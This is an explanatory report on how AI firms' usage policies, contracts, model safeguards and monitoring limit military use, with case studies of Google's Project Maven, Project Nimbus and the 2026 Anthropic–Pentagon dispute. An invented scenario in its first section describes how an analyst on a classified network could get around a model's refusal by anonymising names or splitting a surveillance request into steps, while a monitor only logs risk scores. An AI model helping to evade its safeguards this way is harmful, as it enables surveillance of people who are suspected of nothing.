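# How AI companies revise their rules on military use, and what their staff have changed

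## Usage policies, contracts and the ways staff can object

Companies that build large AI models sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as to businesses and the public. Most publish a usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the models. Some also name red lines, which are uses they say they will not permit on any terms. Since 2018, when Google employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, several companies have rewritten their rules on military work, mostly to allow more of it. Employees have signed petitions against the changes, refused tasks and resigned. In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought publicly over rules on military use.

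The customer in most of these disputes is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. The supplier's published policy is only one possible limit on how the Pentagon uses a model. The contract, the model itself and the supplier's ability to see what the customer is doing can also limit military use.

### Four places for a limit

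| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company, alone and at any time | The company, by cutting off a customer, if it learns of a breach |
| Contract terms | Company and customer together | The company, by complaining, ending supply or suing, again if it learns of a breach |
| Model-level safeguards | The company before delivery; afterwards, on a government system, only with the customer's consent | The model and the filters around it, at the moment of the request |
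| The supplier's view of use | The customer, by granting or withholding access | Whoever can read the records |

The public can read AI companies' usage policies, but they are not always informative. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker argued that the leading AI companies have no coherent policy on military use. She wrote that their rules are vague and change often, which lets executives preserve "optionality". Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, and colleagues often asked her for feedback on military usage policies. She left the company in June 2025.

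Her main example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's openly released models. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the work would have to comply with the usage policy. Shoker pointed out that whether it did depends on how one reads the policy. A tool that turns spoken orders into digital commands might count as helping to build a weapon, or as a separate piece of software inside one. A more innocent explanation for the broad wording is that nobody can list in advance every use of a general-purpose model. Either way, outsiders and employees have trouble working out what the company has promised.

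Contract terms can add to the usage policy or override it. The best public account of how far the two can differ is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling of 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The Pentagon accessed Claude through partner firms' platforms, and by January 2026 those partners had agreed to terms looser than the public ones. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, all of which the public policy appeared to prohibit, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

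Few such contracts are public. In March 2026, six Democratic senators wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, xAI and other suppliers to ask what their contracts contained. The letters (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) include a request for any "specific, legally enforceable protections" against unlawful bulk surveillance of Americans, and for the names of the laws those protections cite.

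Model-level safeguards are either training that makes a model refuse some requests or filters and monitors that the company places around it. They work without anyone having to notice a breach, which makes them stronger than a written rule but also blunter. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A supplier can therefore relax a safeguard for a user it trusts.

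After delivery the supplier loses most of this control. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once the model is running inside a national security system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. The stated reason is that soldiers need to be sure their tools will work when they matter most. The wording leaves unclear whether a refusal that the company trained into the model before delivery would count as preventing use.

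On a commercial service, the supplier can usually inspect activity and suspend an account. It normally cannot see activity on a classified network, a government computer system for secret work with no connection to the internet. Anthropic's government version of Claude, Claude Gov, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The court therefore called the usage policy on this system "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

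### An invented request on a classified network

Suppose a company's usage policy bans domestic mass surveillance, meaning the collection or analysis of bulk data on a country's own residents without suspecting them individually. The company has supplied a model to a defence agency, which runs it on a classified network. An analyst there loads the location records and social media posts of 40,000 people in one American city, all bought from commercial data brokers, and asks the model to rank the people by how closely the agency should watch them.

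The usage policy has no effect by itself at this moment, because it is a page on a website that the analyst may never have read. It could still matter if a supervisor knows of it and takes it seriously, but the company has no part in that.

The supplier does not learn of the request whatever the contract says, but the wording affects how easily the agency's lawyers can object. If the contract repeats the ban, the request is a breach, and the lawyers have a plain reason to stop it. If it contains an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, they have to ask whether the ranking is legal. That is hard to answer, because the agency bought the data lawfully, and Anthropic argued in its talks with the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The president's June memorandum bars "unauthorized or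 unlawful surveillance", but this does not settle the question, because someone in the agency will have authorised the work and a lawyer will have called it lawful.

The model might refuse the request, depending on how the supplier trained it months earlier. This is the only point at which the supplier's wishes directly affect the request. The supplier could train a model to refuse a prompt that openly asks for a watch list of ordinary residents. But if the analyst replaces the names with numbers and asks for a "priority score", or splits the job into a dozen routine steps, the prompt contains much less that would trigger a refusal. A monitor like the one on Claude Gov might record a high risk score, but the analyst would still get the ranking.

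The score then stays with the government. An engineer from the supplier who has a security clearance and works alongside the agency might come across it, but might not be able to tell anyone at the company, since most executives have no clearance. The senators asked the companies whether cleared staff have any procedure for alerting "uncleared corporate leadership" to misuse.

That leaves the agency's own reviewers, and the Pentagon has assigned few people to this kind of work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's responsible-AI office in a report of October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished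 in April. The office's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The office works on practice across the whole department and doesn't check analysts' prompts, so this is indirect evidence about the internal oversight that has to work when the supplier cannot see how its system is used.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known Pentagon rule on AI, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), would not cover the analyst. It applies only to weapons, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms.

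The Pentagon's standard is to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator, normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people.

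Critics and defenders disagree about how much the standard requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor its 2012 predecessor explains what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, defended the wording. It argued that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, that "human in the loop" implies a constant oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and that the important thing is for an accountable person to authorise force before the weapon is launched. Both readings fit the text. Under either, it is hard to agree with Shoker that American policy already provides the human oversight of such weapons that Anthropic asked for, because a weapon that passes both reviews may attack without a person approving each target.

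A weapon's category also helps determine whether the senior review applies. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the directive's definitions have now entered mainstream debates outside the Pentagon, including the February 2026 dispute over Claude and fully autonomous weapons.

Congress has considered putting more of this into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the military to keep records of how it chose its targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. The president's June memorandum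 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version seems to have been published. Either way, the 2023 version was in force during the disputes of early 2026.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses of Claude. In January 2026 it extended the demand to every supplier. In a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed the under secretary for acquisition to add standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, to every contract through which the department buys AI services.

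Hegseth described military AI as a race and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", by which he meant models that do not behave quite as intended. He wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. For a department working at that pace, a separate list of forbidden uses from every supplier is an obstacle. Such lists also raise a constitutional issue, since a company's terms of service are not part of the chain of command from elected leaders to the troops, which the president's June memorandum stresses.

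Critics answer that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it looks. Shoker noted that governments of both parties have stretched the law in wartime, and cited the Bush administration's memos on torture and the Obama administration's way of counting civilian deaths from drone strikes. The six senators told the companies that the clause exposes them to "unacceptable reputational risk and legal uncertainty". Hegseth's memorandum also sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Hegseth did not mention waiving Directive 3000.09, but it is department policy, so the department can rewrite it even if a supplier relies on it to keep its model out of autonomous weapons.

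The June memorandum added a penalty for companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies must end contracts with them as far as the law permits, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the penalty as covering companies that repeatedly limit what the government does with their technology.

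### What staff can do

Employees write the policies, train the models to refuse some requests and install the systems, so they have some influence over each of the four places. When a few employees asked Shoker whether a "lawful purposes" clause was enough protection, she said that depended partly on whether they trusted their leaders to act if something went wrong.

The easiest way for an employee to object is to sign a letter. An open letter lets outsiders count the names, while an internal one lets executives change course without seeming to give in. Some employees can do more by refusing a task, but this hurts the company only if their skills are hard to replace. Others speak privately to a senior colleague whom the executives respect. These conversations leave almost no record, so any account of staff influence probably understates it.

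Outside the company, employees can file a friend-of-the-court brief, in which people who are not parties to a case give a judge their view. They can also form a union and try to bargain over military work, although American labour law protects collective action over pay and conditions more clearly than action over what customers do with a product. Employees who leak a contract or an internal message to a journalist can lose their jobs, and if the material is classified they can go to prison. They can always resign, which attracts attention for a day or two and frees them to speak, but ends the influence they had inside the company.

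### Five tests of influence

A company may change its rules after a protest for unrelated reasons. It may also refuse to change its position in public but make concessions in the wording of a contract. Five tests help distinguish these cases.

1. Did the text of the policy or the contract change after the pressure? A meeting with staff or a new statement of values is not enough.
2. Do the decision-makers, or the customer, say that staff were a reason? Their word counts for more than that of the organisers, who have an interest in claiming success, though executives can have motives of their own for crediting or ignoring their employees.
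3. Was there another sufficient cause, such as a lost bid, a lawsuit, a new law or the founders' own convictions? This is hardest to answer where leaders and staff wanted the same thing, as at Anthropic.
4. Did the change last? A company can withdraw a concession once attention has moved on, and a new chief executive may not feel bound by it.
5. Was there substitution, meaning that the customer got from another supplier what the company refused to provide? If so, the staff changed what their employer did, and the military did what it had planned to do anyway.

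## Google and Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone video. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created it on 26 April 2017 with a short memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones were recording more footage than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to review some of it, first in the campaign against the Islamic State. He wrote that the department had to move much faster on AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors".

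The department did not have the engineers to do this alone. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said in the summer of 2017 that the only way to build such a system was "with commercial partners alongside us". Google became one of those partners that September, and most of its employees did not learn of it until five months later.

### What Google supplied

Maven's first products used computer vision, which is software that recognises things in images. People label the objects in stored video, and engineers train a neural network on the labelled frames until it can find the same kinds of object in new footage. The network then marks those objects and alerts an analyst, who decides what they are and whether they matter. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor said that the first version would cover 38 classes of object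 and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

*Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, was the first press report on the contract. In it, a Google spokesperson said the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

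This was accurate but incomplete, because Google was doing more than supplying free software. Its staff kept an internal timeline of the work, which a journalist later obtained. On 27 October 2017, a team from Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing, visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the product and start testing it in June 2018. The engineers worked with the military on the user interface and on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects. They were also considering "more challenging use-cases". Anyone can download TensorFlow, so if that had been Google's whole contribution, the Pentagon would have lost little when the company left.

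The size of the contract was also disputed. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that Aileen Black of the defence sales team had told colleagues in September 2017 that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She added that as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". Several news reports took this to be Google's expected revenue, but the wording fits the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme at least as well, in which case Google would have received only a share.

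Either sum was small compared with the business that executives hoped would follow. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud services. She was apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which the company needed for other government work, and called that "priceless".

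The same emails show that executives foresaw bad publicity. Google's contract was with an intermediary, ECS Federal, and neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the story would be "red meat to the media" and worried about possible reports that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black expected the news to leak anyway and suggested announcing it on Google's own terms, but the company made no announcement.

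### The protest, February to June 2018

The earliest resistance came from a few engineers and stayed out of the press until June. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), citing four current and former employees, reported that a group of influential engineers in the cloud division had declined early that year to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Agencies that handle secret data often want this feature, and Amazon and Microsoft could already offer it. According to one source, Urs Hölzle, Google's most senior technical executive, listened to the engineers and said the feature would be postponed. Another said only that the engineers had reduced its scope. Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine", and the sources described their refusal as a catalyst for the larger protest.

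In late February, word of Maven spread on an internal mailing list. Some employees were outraged that Google was helping with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised questions that the company should discuss. Conger and Cameron published their report in early March. Google answered that military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns" and that it was developing policies and safeguards. Greene defended the project at a staff meeting.

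Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that became public on 4 April. It began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The letter, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and that it draft, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The signatories argued that Maven put the company's reputation at risk and broke its promise never to jeopardise the trust of its users. About 3,100 people had signed in the early weeks, nearly 4,000 by mid-May and over 4,000 by June, which was roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff.

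Management responded with more discussion. By mid-April, the company was working on a written set of principles, according to *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018). A spokesperson said that the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious work. Greene and others hosted debates between supporters and opponents of Maven. One attendee said the speakers stressed how hard it was to write a policy on the ethical use of machine learning. Employees had expected an update on that policy within weeks and grew impatient when none came.

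In May, about a dozen employees resigned in protest over Maven, Gizmodo (2018) reported. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Several thought that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for work that could lead to killing, and some thought Google should do no military work at all. They also complained that executives had become less open and listened less than before, and some objected to Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who had left in April after about seven years, told Bloomberg that leaders had once paid attention when employees thought a decision was bad. Gizmodo wrote at the time that the pressure seemed "to have done little" to change the company's mind.

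Support also came from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry employees, started a petition asking Google to drop Maven and asking IBM and Amazon to refuse work for the Pentagon. In May more than 90 academics published the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* on the site of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of researchers who want limits on military robots. Its first signatories included Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. By 25 June, 1,179 people had signed the letter.

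The academics made a more detailed case than the employees had. American drone strikes sometimes targeted people for patterns in their behaviour, without any known hostile act, and United Nations experts had questioned whether this was legal. The academics argued that more accurate image recognition would not fix this, because the problem was how the military chose whom to kill. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or remove human review. The military would then be "just a short step away" from using drones that killed without supervision.

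The leaked emails appeared on 31 May, and staff could compare Greene's $9 million figure with the sales team's figures. On Friday 1 June, Greene told employees that Google would not seek another contract when the current one expired in March 2019. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* carries Gizmodo's account, based on three people. According to them, Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been "terrible for the company", and that it had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively.

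A week later she wrote to staff to admit that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She regretted not correcting it sooner, but had feared that the correction would leak and "start another 'press cycle'". Google had kept the contract quiet in 2017 out of a similar fear. In both cases the secrecy probably damaged employees' trust in Google more than an early announcement would have.

### The AI Principles

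Google published its principles on 7 June 2018. Most of the text sets out seven broad aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Pichai described them as "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions. The part that answered the protest was a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

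1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, though where the risk of harm is material Google could still proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
2. weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
3. surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms";
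4. technologies meant for purposes that conflict with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Immediately below, Google wrote that it would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would actively look for more such work.

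The principles banned much less than the "warfare technology" employees had wanted ruled out, and may not have ruled out even Maven. Google could say that the software's principal purpose was to sort video, and that a person stood between the software and any strike. An opponent could reply that finding people and vehicles for an air force at war "directly" facilitates injury. The surveillance clause depends on unspecified norms, and Google itself would decide whether a project broke them. Google also kept working under the Maven contract for nine months after publishing the principles.

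The pledge covered only AI, not the other services a military customer might buy from Google. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from around the end of February 2019 in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, explained that another technology company would take over the Maven work. That company would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing, "rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services". Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. It was consistent with the wording of the principles, but probably few of those who had signed the letter expected Google's computers to go on supporting Maven.

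### The JEDI bid

On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google said it would not compete for JEDI. The reason most often remembered is that the company "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its AI principles, as it said in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. This concern was plausible, because the Pentagon's chief information officer had said that the system would "revolutionize how we fight and win wars", and the winner could have had little control over what the military ran on it.

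Google's second reason, given in the same sentence, was that parts of the contract were beyond its current government certifications. It also criticised the Pentagon for choosing a single supplier, and said that if there had been several, it would have submitted "a compelling solution for portions" of the work. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle had made the same complaint because they believed the Pentagon had written the requirements to suit Amazon.

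These explanations can all be true. If the Pentagon had split the contract, Google could have bid only for the parts that it was certified to do and that its principles allowed. But Google lacked some certifications and faced a strong favourite, so it also had a good commercial reason to withdraw, and it gained by presenting the decision as a matter of principle. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) noted that it was unclear why Google had waited until the last week to withdraw. Some people asked why the principles ruled out the Pentagon contract while Google continued to work on Dragonfly, a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship.

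The protest may have contributed to the certification problem that Google later cited. Bloomberg had reported in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without measures such as the air gap, which the protesting engineers had declined to build. How much their refusal contributed is uncertain, because the feature was not especially difficult, Google could have assigned other people to it, and the company already trailed Amazon and Microsoft in certifications before anyone refused.

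### Maven after Google

Maven did not depend on Google. The Pentagon had reportedly been using Maven's algorithms against the Islamic State since December 2017, six months before analysts were due to begin testing Google's product. Amazon had competed for the contract, and according to Black's emails, Amazon's cloud division already handled some of the programme's work. Walker did not name the firm that took over Google's share in 2019. By 2026 Maven was a system supplied by Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

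Maven had also become much more than a tool for labelling video. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

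The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web (June 2026) quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

The academics' 2018 forecast was partly right. Maven grew from recognising objects into helping to choose targets, at a pace that leaves little time to review each one. But their central prediction was that drones would kill with no human control, and the accounts of the Iran war do not establish that. The reports on Minab describe people relying too much on a machine, which was the earlier stage in the academics' argument.

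### Whether the withdrawal harmed national security

The Pentagon said little in public when Google pulled out, and its spokeswoman declined to discuss relations between a main contractor and a subcontractor. Harwell (2018), in *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections*, called the decision a setback for the department's efforts to use AI. Google's decision also caused enough anger in Washington that Pichai met senior defence officials that autumn to ease tensions.

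The case against Google follows from the reasons for starting Maven. Work believed that rivals were catching up, and Cukor said that the country was already "in an AI arms race". If the best computer-vision engineers work for a few private companies and those companies refuse to help, American forces will have worse tools than they could have had. They may also misidentify who is in a building or vehicle more often, so a refusal does not necessarily spare civilians.

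Some critics were as troubled by who had made the decision as by its effects. Michael Brown, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, told a security conference in 2021 that a well-organised group of protesters had "started to dictate an agenda of activism". Fortune (2021) quoted Brown as saying that military veterans and members of veterans' families at Google outnumbered the protesters, and that management had not fully agreed with the protesters. William Schneider, a former Reagan administration official, contrasted the American flags in defence contractors' offices with Google's lack of any "patriotic identity". He said that Microsoft and Oracle, which were both competing for Pentagon cloud business, had paid for the briefing at which he spoke.

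The protesters did not dispute that the software could help the military, but they argued that Google had obligations to others. The academics said that a company holding personal data on people all over the world should not put its skills at the service of one country's armed forces, least of all without public debate. The employees also responded to the suggestion that Google was only a supplier and the Pentagon would decide how to use the tool. They wrote in their letter: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." The Software Ethics Casebook, a collection of teaching cases, includes that line. Brown's figure of 5 per cent is a small minority of the workforce, but the executives who signed the contract without telling most of the staff were also a small minority.

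There is little public evidence that Google's departure harmed American security. Google completed the contract, helped with the handover and let the next contractor rent its computers. The departure may still have delayed the programme or lowered its quality in ways that remain secret. The Pentagon was probably more worried that employees at other companies would copy the protest, and the record of the next few years is more relevant to that worry than what happened to Maven.

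### What the five tests find

Google had no published ban on AI for weapons before the protest, but it had one by 7 June. The company met neither of the letter's two demands in full, because it let the contract expire instead of cancelling it and limited the ban to weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Its response still went far beyond a statement of values, because it also gave up a paid contract that executives had hoped would lead to much larger ones.

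The evidence that staff were one reason Google did not renew the contract is unusually good. Greene blamed the backlash in front of her own employees, when it would have been easier to say that the company's priorities had shifted. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. Brown, who had no motive to flatter the protesters, also credited them with the outcome. But he did not speak for Google, and the word "backlash" covers the bad press and the academics' letter as well as the petition. Employees also contributed to much of the wider backlash by talking to journalists and leaking the emails.

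Causes other than staff protest explain some parts of the outcome better than others. Maven involved no lost bid, lawsuit or new law, and the sales team had strong reasons to want a renewal. In early March, a month before the letter to Pichai became public, Google had promised a policy on machine learning, so it would probably have published some principles anyway. But it made that promise after the argument on the mailing list had begun, and nothing suggests that it was planning a ban on weapons work before then. In the case of JEDI, Google's missing certifications might have been enough to keep the company out. The Pentagon carried on with the project, so Fortune overstated what employees did when it later wrote that they had "successfully lobbied to kill" it.

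Google's concessions weakened in stages. The Intercept (2019) reported in July that Gradient Ventures, an investment fund run by Google, was backing a start-up that helped the Army analyse battlefield drone data. Anonymous employees said that this appeared to get around the company's commitment to vet such work. By late 2021 Google was seeking part of the contract that replaced JEDI, and in February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Employees also lost ways to organise. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, as saying that the company had since shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. The 2018 protest had started on an internal mailing list.

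The Pentagon fully replaced Google, finding another supplier within nine months and going on to build a far more powerful system. How much that counts against the protest depends on what the protesters wanted. Those who signed the letter to Pichai asked only that Google stay out of "the business of war", and for several years they largely got that. The Tech Workers Coalition and the academics wanted the whole industry to refuse such work and an international treaty against autonomous weapons, but got neither.

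## How Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2019–2025

When Google published its AI principles in June 2018, DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, already had a stricter promise. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who runs DeepMind, said in a 2015 interview that the terms of the sale ruled out any military or surveillance use of its technology. Tiku and De Vynck cited that interview in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* in 2025, when Google was changing its rules.

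A condition against all military use was much broader than the 2018 principles, in which Google ruled out weapons but welcomed other work for the armed forces. The condition was a private term of a sale, and Google has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell how long it applied or who could have enforced it once the founders were Google employees.

DeepMind's leaders had also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their technology. TIME reported in August 2024 that the board met only once, and the AI principles soon replaced it. In 2021 the leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory. Google's cloud division now bundled DeepMind's models into software it sold to governments and armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry. One DeepMind employee told TIME that military work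 wasn't "really our decision any more".

### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

DeepMind also signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, announced the pledge on 18 July 2018, six weeks after Google published its principles. The signatories agreed that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". Because no international laws prohibited such weapons, they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them (Meyer, 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*).

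More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by that day. DeepMind signed as an organisation, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). Hassabis and his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, Defense One (2018) reported.

Conn explained that the pledge covered weapons that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It left out drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, so a signatory could have worked on Project Maven without breaking it. But the word "support" covers more than building a weapon, and could include supplying a general-purpose model to someone who builds one. Under its wording, nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and it bound DeepMind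 and the people who signed, not Google as a whole.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Israel's government chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing and AI services under Project Nimbus, a joint contract worth $1.2 billion. The customers include the Israel Defense Forces, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board*.

Google said that Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The policy forbids customers to use Google's products for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". A spokesperson told TIME that Nimbus was not meant for "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. This described the contract's purpose but did not rule out Israeli agencies running such workloads on Google's computers.

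Journalists found closer military links than that statement suggests. In April 2024 TIME reported that Google had a direct contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military. Soon afterwards, according to HR Dive, The Intercept reported that at least two of Israel's leading state-owned arms makers had to buy any cloud services they needed from Google and Amazon. Tiku and De Vynck cited internal documents showing that Google gave Israel's defence ministry and armed forces greater access to its AI tools after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. None of these reports established what the military did with the tools. The protesters said the military was using the technology to kill people in Gaza, which Google disputed.

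Google may not have known either. Several employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has only a limited view of what government customers do on its systems, so it might be unable to tell whether one was breaking the acceptable use policy. A supplier that has agreed not to monitor its customers can therefore know almost as little about what they do on an ordinary commercial cloud as on a classified network.

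Employees of both companies had campaigned against Nimbus for years, and stepped up the campaign when the war in Gaza began. On 16 April 2024 the group No Tech for Apartheid led protests at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Alba and Love (2024) reported that protesters in New York and California sat in for nearly ten hours. Police arrested at least nine people, and Google dismissed 28 employees almost at once. Google dismissed about 20 more the following week, according to National Review. The organisers put the total at around 50, which Google declined to confirm.

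Google responded to a petition in 2018 by holding staff debates and eventually changing its policy, but after a sit-in in 2024 it dismissed employees within two days. Some of that difference comes from the form of protest, since many employers that tolerate a petition would dismiss people for occupying an office.

On 29 April the dismissed workers took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects private-sector employees' rights. KXLF reported that they accused Google of unfairly firing about 50 people or placing them on leave, and that they wanted their jobs back. No ruling or settlement seems to have become public.

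Two similar cases suggest that the workers were unlikely to win. In 2019 Google fired employees from a group that opposed its cloud work for US immigration authorities. The fired employees eventually settled on secret terms, according to Dave and Love. Their lawyer said they gave up the chance to reveal more about Project Vivian, which she described as Google's effort to quell staff activism. In 2026 the labour board released an attorney's memo on Microsoft's dismissal of two employees who organised a protest over Gaza. The attorney concluded that the dismissals were lawful because the protest was not clearly enough tied to the employees' own work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. Google's protesters might have had a better argument on that point, because they were objecting to a product that their company built and sold.

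### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

In a letter dated 16 May 2024, a month after the sit-ins, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, asked its leaders to end its military ties. They wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", though they linked to TIME's report on Israel and to allegations that Israel used AI for mass surveillance and for choosing targets in Gaza.

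The letter asked DeepMind's leaders to:

- investigate claims that armed forces and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud customers;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology;
- create a governance body to keep future military customers from using it.

The signatories argued that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against Google's AI principles. That was a broad reading, because the principles allowed other military work. The employees would have had a better case under the 2014 condition, but that agreement was between Google and DeepMind's founders. Their objection to Google's standard statement about Nimbus was stronger, because the statement did not deny that Google's technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. One signatory called the statement "so specifically unspecific" that nobody could tell what it meant.

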